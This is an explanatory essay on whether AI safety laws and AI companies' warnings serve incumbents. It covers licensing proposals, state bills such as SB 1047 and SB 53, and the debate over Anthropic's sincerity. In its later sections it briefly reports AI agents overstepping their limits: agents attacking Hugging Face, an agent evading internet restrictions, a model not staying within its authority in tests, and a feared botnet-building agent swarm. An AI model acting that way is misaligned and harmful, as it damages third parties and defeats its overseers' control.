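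Yet they recommend more regulation of the leading companies. They want competition authorities to examine exclusive cloud contracts, acquisitions of start-ups and early access for favoured business partners. They also suggest that governments may need to regulate the most advanced developers much like public utilities, with safety standards and possibly licences. Combining these measures is risky because a badly designed licence could strengthen the monopoly it was meant to restrain.

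More competition does not always make AI safer. Vipra and Korinek warn that competitors may neglect safety to release products sooner, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But a company with monopoly profits can afford larger and more dangerous models, and has more money to influence its regulator. A rule that concentrates the industry could therefore make AI either safer or more dangerous.

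### Costs that a size limit doesn't remove

The usual reply to the charge that AI safety rules protect big companies is to exempt small ones. Stigler might have expected such exemptions, because he noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. For example, when the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest got 3.8%.

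However, an exemption for small companies does little to help a newcomer that can challenge the leaders. If a law covers only frontier models, any company that reaches the frontier has to obey it. This matters most for licensing, which takes time as well as money. Suppose officials take six months to approve a model, and the start-up that made it spends $10 million a month on salaries and rented chips. The wait costs the start-up $60 million, twelve times the yearly bill in the earlier example. An established company can keep selling its previous model while it waits. The newcomer's model might no longer be impressive by the time it is approved, since first place in AI has typically changed hands within weeks.

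Liability for open-weight models can also hurt companies that a law exempts. Ball notes that developers of these models often can't monitor how people use them or guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because anyone with the weights can remove them. A law that holds the developer liable for any resulting harm may lead it to keep its models closed. Thousands of start-ups that never train a large model would then have to buy access from a few big companies. This might be justified if a released model could help someone kill thousands of people, but the companies selling closed models would still benefit.

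Rules can also make the leading companies' existing practices mandatory. Yandle's example is a provision of Magna Carta that required all cloth woven in England to have the dimensions London's weavers already used, so only weavers outside London had to change their looms. An AI law that prescribed one company's tests or software would work the same way. A law that lets each developer write its own safety plan is less of a problem, particularly if the leaders have to publish theirs, because newcomers can then copy them.

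Where the threshold is set also matters. Ball objects that fixed computing thresholds catch smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. A revenue threshold avoids that problem but can miss well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, raised billions of dollars before it sold anything, so a law based only on revenue would treat it as a small business.

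### Who has to make the product safe?

Most AI products pass through at least two companies. One builds a general model, and another adapts it for a particular use, such as screening patients. A regulator could make either company, or both, responsible for safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this choice.

In the model's simplest form, a "generalist" first brings the product to some level of safety, and a "specialist" can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Before either company invests, the regulator may set a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

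Suppose that revenue equals the final level of safety and that the companies split it equally. Without regulation, each company keeps improving the product until a little more safety would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. That happens when each has added 0.25, so the product ends up at 0.5. Putting different minimums into the formulas gives these results:

| Minimum level of safety | Added by the generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
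|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the generalist only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The second row shows the backfiring effect. The law forces the specialist to reach 0.49 whatever the generalist does, so the generalist stops investing in safety and leaves it entirely to the specialist. The product becomes slightly less safe than it was without a law. The generalist's profit rises by almost a third, while the specialist's nearly disappears. A minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety further, to 0.38.

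Regulating both companies can help them both. Each would gain if the other invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so unless the law makes their promises believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may explain why some companies ask for regulation. If so, a company can want a rule without wanting to hurt its competitors.

The model has only one generalist, so it can't show whether a rule would stop a new developer from challenging OpenAI or Google. It also assumes that customers will pay for safety, which they may not if the danger falls on other people. Laufer and colleagues tried a more complicated version, still with one generalist, in which customers also pay for performance and the companies bargain over the revenue. They simulated nearly 50,000 games and again found both harmful rules and rules that benefited everyone.

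The second row resembles a real lobbying campaign in which, according to Vipra and Korinek, Google, Microsoft and others urged the EU to regulate the companies that use general-purpose models rather than those that provide them. This supports the critics' view that large companies shape rules to suit themselves. But the companies wanted to keep the rules from applying to model developers, whom most safety advocates want to regulate.

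### The licensing proposals of 2023

The charge that AI safety rules protect big companies fits the licensing proposals of 2023 best. In May of that year, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI systems above a certain level of capability. He also suggested safety standards and independent audits, and said he didn't want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects. The same month, Microsoft published a plan that included licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

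Two months later, Markus Anderljung published *Frontier AI Regulation* with more than twenty co-authors, including Korinek and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They proposed standards for assessing a model's risks before release, letting outsiders examine it, and monitoring it afterwards. Developers would have to register and report to the government, and a regulator would need some way to enforce the standards, with licensing as one option. Toner recalls that for months afterwards, the part of the AI policy community concerned with existential risk treated licensing as its standard recommendation.

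A company that already had money, lawyers and a leading model would have found it much easier to get a licence than a newcomer would. Altman's promise to spare smaller companies would have helped most of them, but not one that was about to overtake OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek made a similar point about OpenAI's proposals that year, arguing that they would burden established firms less than newcomers, whatever OpenAI intended.

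The industry was divided, though, and some of the companies that a licensing cartel would likely have included didn't favor licensing. At the same Senate hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed a new AI agency and argued for regulating particular uses. Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to spread the work among existing agencies.

Safety advocates gave up on licensing fairly quickly. In August 2023 Toner helped run two workshops on how a licensing system might work, and the organizers concluded that it wasn't feasible, "at least at that time". The critics were right that a licence could protect incumbents, but an argument against licences in 2023 can't simply be reused against the bills that followed.

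### What the states did

State legislators tried to regulate only the largest developers. The three best-known bills, shown in the table, all use the same threshold as Biden's executive order, 10^26 computing operations.

| Bill | Who has the main duties | What they must do | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above the threshold that cost more than $100 million to train | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, take reasonable care to prevent disasters, pay for yearly audits | Elon Musk in favour, Anthropic cautiously so; OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz against |
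| California's SB 53, signed in 2025 | Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI wanted other agreements to count instead; Andreessen Horowitz critical |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Much the same companies as SB 53, after amendments | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version |

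SB 1047 had the heaviest duties of the three. In August 2024 OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Meta complained that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Anthropic had asked for changes in July, and legislators made several of them, including dropping a proposed new state regulator. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. So one leading company did help shape the bill, but dropping the regulator spared every other company from it too.

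Newsom's reason for vetoing SB 1047 is awkward for both sides. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. Supporters had set that limit partly to spare small companies.

OpenAI, Google and Meta do not seem to be the bootleggers here, since bootleggers are supposed to want the law. Toner and her colleague Zachary Arnold described similar opposition in an op-ed summarized by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They wrote that large technology companies and investors were preparing to fight practical controls on AI, whatever the reason for the controls, by warning about lost innovation and competition from China.

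But opposition from a big company doesn't prove that a bill would have helped small ones. A company may fight a rule that would hurt its competitors more than itself, because it would rather have no rule. The letters show what the companies wanted, but working out the costs requires reading the text of the law.

On that test, SB 53 gives incumbents little protection. Any developer above the computing threshold has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue have to publish a full safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Nobody needs permission to release a model. The fine is the part of the law that most obviously favours the largest companies. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million and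 0.002% for one with $50 billion.

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would turn practices that it and other leading developers already followed into law. This is a mild form of the London weavers' advantage, because Anthropic had already paid for work that a competitor might now have to start. But the law doesn't make anyone adopt Anthropic's framework, and a competitor whose revenue has just passed $500 million can afford to write its own.

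Andreessen Horowitz, Andreessen's venture capital firm, still thought SB 53 might squeeze out start-ups and strengthen the biggest companies. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, credited the law with taking account of start-ups, but objected to regulating how companies develop AI at all. If other states all pass slightly different versions, the combined cost could become a burden. If five states each had rules that cost $5 million to follow, a company at the revenue threshold would spend 5% of its revenue on compliance, which is a good reason to make the rules match. In 2025, OpenAI similarly asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government.

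New York brought its law closer to California's. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no revenue threshold. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that large fines for minor technical breaches could endanger smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it with amendments that added a $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. A "bootlegger" would be expected to favor burdens on smaller competitors, but Anthropic, a leading developer, argued against one. Lower fines also benefited Anthropic, however.

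### Who checks the companies?

Two other California bills, introduced in 2025 and still pending in 2026, concern the people who inspect AI systems. SB 813 resembles Ball's plan for private governance. Its early version would have the state's attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI developers. Certified developers could use their certification as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Participation would be voluntary.

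A voluntary scheme can still favour large companies. Suppose a certificate costs $2 million a year and saves its holder lawsuits that would otherwise cost 0.5% of revenue. It would save $250 million a year for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but only $250,000 for one with $50 million. A company would need at least $400 million in revenue to cover the certificate's cost. Smaller companies would remain exposed to lawsuits that their largest competitors could defend more easily. Customers might also begin to insist on a certificate, which would make the scheme less voluntary in practice. Charging small developers less would fix much of this.

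AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with the state, set standards of conduct for them and give the public a way to report misconduct. Its direct costs fall on auditors rather than developers. If the requirements were expensive to meet, a few big accounting firms might do most of the audits and charge high prices. But auditors who depend on the companies they audit are easy to capture, so some rule about their independence is probably worth the cost.

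### Where the charge fits

The charge of protecting incumbents is most convincing against rules that require permission before a company can compete. It also applies to duties placed only on businesses that adapt other companies' models, liability so broad that nobody will release open weights, and standards that copy one leader's methods. It applies to a flat compliance cost with no exemption too, though a cost of $5 million would matter much less than the price of chips.

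The charge that safety rules protect the largest companies doesn't fit laws like SB 53 well, since they make the richest developers publish their plans and report their accidents. Those duties may turn out to be useless, and someone who thinks catastrophic risk is imaginary will call them a waste of money, but that is a different complaint. Whether a new bill, such as Illinois's SB 315 of 2026, would protect incumbents depends on what it would cost the next company trying to join them.

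Critics who worry mainly about market concentration also have more direct remedies than opposing safety rules. Competition authorities could challenge exclusive deals for computing power or stop a leading company from buying a promising rival. Either would probably help a newcomer more than saving it the cost of a safety report.

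## Are AI companies' own warnings a bid for advantage?

A company can profit from a rule that it sincerely thinks the public needs, so we can't tell from the effects of AI laws why AI companies ask for them. Most people inside these companies who warn about AI probably mean what they say. But their employers have gained from the warnings, and much of the conduct that people cite as proof of sincerity or of self-interest fits either motive equally well.

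### What would count as evidence?

An action is good evidence of sincerity only if a cynical company would be unlikely to take it. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a company is sincere, and the company then publishes an alarming essay. If a sincere company would do that 80% of the time and a cynical one 60%, the chance that it is sincere rises only to 57% (80 divided by 140). Suppose instead that the company quietly gives up several months of sales for safety. If a sincere company would do that 40% of the time and a cynical one 5%, the chance rises to 89% (40 divided by 45). These percentages are invented, but they show why one costly decision can be stronger evidence of sincerity than several essays.

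| What a company does | Why a sincere company might do it | Why a self-interested company might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Warns the public | People should know about the danger | The product sounds powerful and its maker sounds trustworthy |
| Asks all the leading companies to slow down together | Safety research needs time | It saves money without losing its place |
| Asks for a federal law | The law would restrain careless rivals | The law might replace stricter state laws or burden newcomers |
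| Slows down alone | The danger is worth the lost sales | The delay is cheap, or the reputation is worth more |
| Drops a promise to stop | A less careful rival would take the lead | The promise has begun to cost money |

Calls for a joint slowdown are especially hard to interpret, because a company could benefit from one whether or not it believes its own warnings. Two companies might each spend $20 billion a year on new models, mainly to keep up with each other. If both halve their spending, each saves $10 billion and neither falls behind. If only one does, it saves the same amount but may lose its customers. A company's willingness to slow down alone is therefore better evidence that it believes its warnings than its support for a pact would be.

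Both motives can also be present in the same company. Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that developers carry on despite the danger because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that their rivals are less responsible, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

### Jack Clark and David Sacks

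In October 2025 the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay called *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that they are real creatures. He wrote that AI was "more akin to something grown than something made", and that its makers did not fully understand it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused him of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

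The accusation had some basis, since Anthropic had taken a side in a fight over regulation a month earlier by endorsing SB 53, California's transparency law for the largest developers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company said it would rather have federal rules but that AI would advance before Washington agreed on them.

Amodei replied the following week, pointing out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that many of Anthropic's customers were start-ups, so it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm them. This is a good answer for start-ups that buy AI models, but it doesn't cover a start-up that wants to build a model as good as Claude, the kind a market leader would have reason to fear.

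Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He attributed the quarrel to a real disagreement about the technology. Sacks saw gradual improvement in a competitive market, while Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself. Albergotti's conclusion is a journalist's judgement, formed after years of listening to corporate claims, and is weaker evidence than a decision that required a sacrifice would be.

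He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but thought that made matters worse. Shapira accused the company of "tractability washing", meaning making a dangerous project look manageable. He argued that if even the people most afraid of AI are building it, everyone else will feel free to build it too.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly" required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if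 its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on a published roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. One executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeated the remark.

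If a company drops a promise once keeping it becomes expensive, we learn little about its motives. We would expect a self-interested company to do this, but the race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows why a sincere one might do the same. If the sincere company stops and a careless rival wins, the world may be in more danger than if it had kept going.

Anthropic's loosening of its Responsible Scaling Policy is better evidence about how reliable such promises are than about whether the company's warnings are a bid for advantage. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled complaining to Anthropic employees that the company had broken an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He said they had offered him the policy as the firm commitment, telling him more than a dozen times that it bound the company as the mast bound Odysseus.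 Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. If their progress was a good enough reason to loosen the policy, staff should have mentioned that when they were using the policy to reassure people.

### A call to slow down

In January 2026 Amodei still wanted to keep his distance from the most alarmed safety advocates. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026), he urged people to avoid "doomerism", which he described as quasi-religious thinking about AI risk. He complained that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices had called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them. His criticism is close to the charge of safetyism, except that he believes the danger is serious.

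By September Amodei wanted a slowdown himself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, he thought AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since the summer. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

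He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** Each leading company would give outside inspectors the kind of access that employees have, much as some banks have supervisors working on site. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies:** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some agreements of this kind raise legal problems.
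3. **Global coordination:** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones that each side could verify.

Amodei thought coordination would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". That may make it easier to win support for the plan, but it also means Amodei would give up little by supporting it.

The timing is also consistent with self-interest. In the same essay he dismissed the pause that safety advocates had requested in 2023, when OpenAI was ahead and Anthropic was trying to catch up. He came to support slowing down when Anthropic was at or near the front. He explained that the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them, and compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explanation is also plausible, because researchers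 could hardly have learned how a swarm of agents behaves from an AI system that couldn't act for long on its own.

Altman said he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported, and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules days before. Elon Musk said "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

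Self-interest could explain each of these endorsements, but it could also explain almost any other position the companies' heads might have taken. A leader might want to freeze the race while it is ahead, and a company further back, such as Musk's, might want the leaders to wait. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta was also behind, suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and self-interest could explain that too.

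President Trump rejected the idea, repeating that whoever wins AI wins. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman answered that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize instead. Alberto also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A White House adviser had also made much the same accusation against Amodei's company.

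Sacks turned his attention to Coxon's resignation. His argument on the *All-In* podcast, as retold and extended by amuse, in *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article that takes his side, was about who had spread the news:

- *The Wall Street Journal* published its story about 18 minutes before Coxon posted his own announcement, so somebody had briefed the newspaper in advance.
- The first people to share the announcement with comments included Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Daniel Kokotajlo.
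- A fund associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn had recommended $516,000 for Encode in 2025 and more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's organization. Tallinn had also led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021.
- Coxon revealed no hidden incident. When *Wired* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet."

The article concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone's post. The briefing and the quick responses suggest that Coxon or his allies planned the publicity, but people who resign in protest usually want attention. Coxon also accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", which was a strange way to promote a company about to sell shares. It was stranger still that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and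 said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

The theory that Encode serves Anthropic's interests is also harder to believe because, by late October, Calvin was publicly asking what Anthropic even was and listing nine reasons to distrust it.

### Draft laws and campaign money

One of Calvin's reasons was a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and sent to some congressional offices, as Politico revealed that autumn. Companies would have to test their models, share the findings and let independent evaluators review them regularly. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

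Safety advocates objected mostly that the bill would have overridden important parts of state law and that its enforcement powers were weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, accused Anthropic's policy team of putting the company's business interests ahead of safety. He also quoted Charlie Bullock, who found the bill "pretty reasonable" by the industry's standards. Bullock suggested an innocent reason for the weak emergency powers: a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them. Anthropic had grounds for that fear, since it was in a legal battle with the White House over its restrictions on military use of its models.

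Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft left out ideas too new to put into legal language, and that the company wanted to override state law only narrowly. He promised to revise that part. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces his statement.

Amodei moved further towards the advocates' position in his next essay, published on 30 November. He wrote that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to be stricter, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from stricter state laws and lawsuits would have asked for the opposite. But the essay is not binding, and the draft bill contains what Anthropic asked for when it expected fewer readers.

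AI companies and their investors also fund election campaigns on both sides of the debate over regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger rules. If political donations prove that a company's arguments are a cover for its interests, the same is true of Andreessen's warnings against regulation. Brockman's donations also seem inconsistent with OpenAI's later request for mandatory national rules, unless OpenAI wanted those rules because they might replace state ones.

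### The MisAnthropic Statement

The harshest attack on Anthropic's motives came largely from people who share its fears. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published the three-sentence *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet is racing "to build it first". It adds that the company used safety as a brand to attract investors and staff, weakened its pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

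At least 80 people had signed by the time it appeared, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included three prominent safety advocates: Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The founders of the protest group PauseAI signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos. Other signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face.

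Verdon wants AI to advance as fast as possible and PauseAI wants it to stop, so their joint signature is evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not of what anyone should do about it. The Center for AI Safety also understated its own role at first. On the day, it announced that it had "joined" the coalition, but its later newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, said the Center had led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed.

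Tegmark said that Anthropic's leaders warned of extinction in public but were "pedal to the metal" on self-improving AI in private, and boasted about it to investors. But the boast was public too. Anthropic's published share prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reported. The company later raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic thus presented the same speed-up to investors as a competitive advantage and to the public as a danger.

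Both descriptions can be accurate, because a technology that lets a company improve its products faster may also become harder to control. OpenAI's founders reasoned in 2015 that if someone was going to build powerful AI, they would prefer to do it themselves. The statement's supporters don't need to show that Anthropic is lying. In a comment quoted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), Hendrycks warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". He accuses Anthropic of being so sure of its own good intentions that it can justify nearly anything, which differs from Sacks's earlier accusation that the company was pretending to be afraid.

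In his defence, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a careful company can get others to follow its example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a new recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few conversations like this. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

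If doing good requires being in front, a company can describe most of what it would do for money, including raising $81 billion, as part of its mission. Amodei adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Yet Calvin's list includes a comment from Anthropic, after a White House meeting in September, that "you can’t do safety from second place".

The Center for AI Safety also thinks money has discouraged other safety groups from criticizing Anthropic. It claims in its newsletter that Anthropic's leaders built most of the field and are "roughly its sole funder". That is an exaggeration, because Tallinn and the donors behind Open Philanthropy have funded much of the field, though they too have invested in Anthropic. The worry could become more serious now that the company's founders can sell their shares, 80% of which they have promised to give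 away. That promise also weakens the idea that they are motivated by personal wealth.

### What did the delays cost?

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* sets Calvin's list of Anthropic's actions beside the one Amodei gave in reply. Calvin pointed to $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and the loss of the pledge to pause. Amodei cited strict filters against biological misuse, the quarrel with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to Chinese companies, and the decision to hold back the Mythos model, but conceded that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepted that the choices Amodei listed had been expensive, but thought circumstances had forced several of them on the company.

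Some of Anthropic's actions are better evidence than others that its warnings are sincere. Supporting limits on chip exports to China fits Amodei's fears about authoritarian governments, but it also handicaps Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Defying the Pentagon risked losing a rich customer and provoking it to retaliate. Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos from February to June 2026, Amodei wrote in October. He didn't emphasize that sacrifice until months afterwards, and a company seeking only publicity would have been less likely to wait. But Mythos could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and a disaster involving it might have hurt Anthropic more than the delay did.

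OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. It paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, and paused more training in September after another agent got around its internet restrictions. *The Wall Street Journal* then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. These steps slowed OpenAI in a close race. But an agent that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and one that attacks other companies can expose its maker to legal action, so a company that cared only about profit might have done the same.

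Anthropic announced its best-publicized delay in the essay of 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. It had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January for its next model, to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that he called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had also moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

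An engineer's blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, makes a good case for doubt. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or will be able to check the new one. The company had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in its prospectus on 26 October, before the essay made it headline news. Its new products came out ten days after the September essay and ten days before the share sale. As the post acknowledges, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

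Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay was published, reaching $98.85. That gain was worth roughly $130 billion at the number of shares implied by the sale. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters for the price. Index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the essay can't be credited with the whole gain. But investors didn't punish Anthropic for slowing down, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence of sincerity.

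Anthropic also announced that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every three months, a 14-day pause would take up about 15% of the time between models, while a pause of 60 to 90 days would take up between two thirds and nearly all of it. Anthropic has therefore adopted the short pause alone and asked for the long one to bind every company. A company worried about being overtaken would do that whether it was sincere or not.

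The delay seems inconsistent with Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge to pause. In February an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to promise to stop alone while competitors raced ahead, but in November the company slowed down alone while Google was releasing one new model after another. Either competition allows more caution than the executive implied, or Anthropic lost little by waiting six weeks. Instead of the written rule, Amodei now offers a sentence in parentheses saying that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, "we would stop".

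### Can a self-interested warning be true?

Safety advocates reply to the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch by arguing that the warnings are older than the companies. Alan Turing said in 1951 that people should eventually expect machines to take control, and Amodei was working on AI risk in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. Advocates also argue that many people who give the warnings would gain nothing from the companies' success. Soares and the founders of PauseAI want a halt that would destroy Anthropic's business. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote in response to Amodei's November essay that "laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

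Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, and Meta would have to pay for tests it would prefer to avoid. Disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would leave hardly anyone in the debate who understands the technology.

The advocates' most important reply is that a company's motive for making a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. This reply works well for claims that outsiders can check. For example, METR, an independent research group that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack, so nobody has to rely on Amodei's account alone.

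A company's motives matter when the public has only its word for a claim, as when Anthropic says that an unreleased model is too dangerous to sell or that Claude "leads" a quarter of its research. Embedded evaluators would help if they had enough access, because outsiders could then see some of the evidence for themselves. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

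None of these replies rebuts the critics' argument that sincere people can still serve incumbents. Yandle's Baptists were sincere, and the bootleggers still profited. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made this argument against Amodei's November proposals. He complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would be able to switch it off. He also thought that rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them", as paraphrased in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account.

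The waiting period alone wouldn't keep new companies out of the market. It restricts how a company uses a new model in its own research, so a newcomer could still sell its model to customers in the meantime. Two of Amodei's other proposals come closer to what Le Pogam fears. Officials could stop a company from training or releasing a model if independent tests showed unacceptable risks, or if the safeguards fell short of a standard set for the model's level of capability. These powers would work much like licensing and would similarly favour established companies over newcomers. Amodei's sincerity wouldn't change that effect, and it might make Congress more willing to grant the powers.
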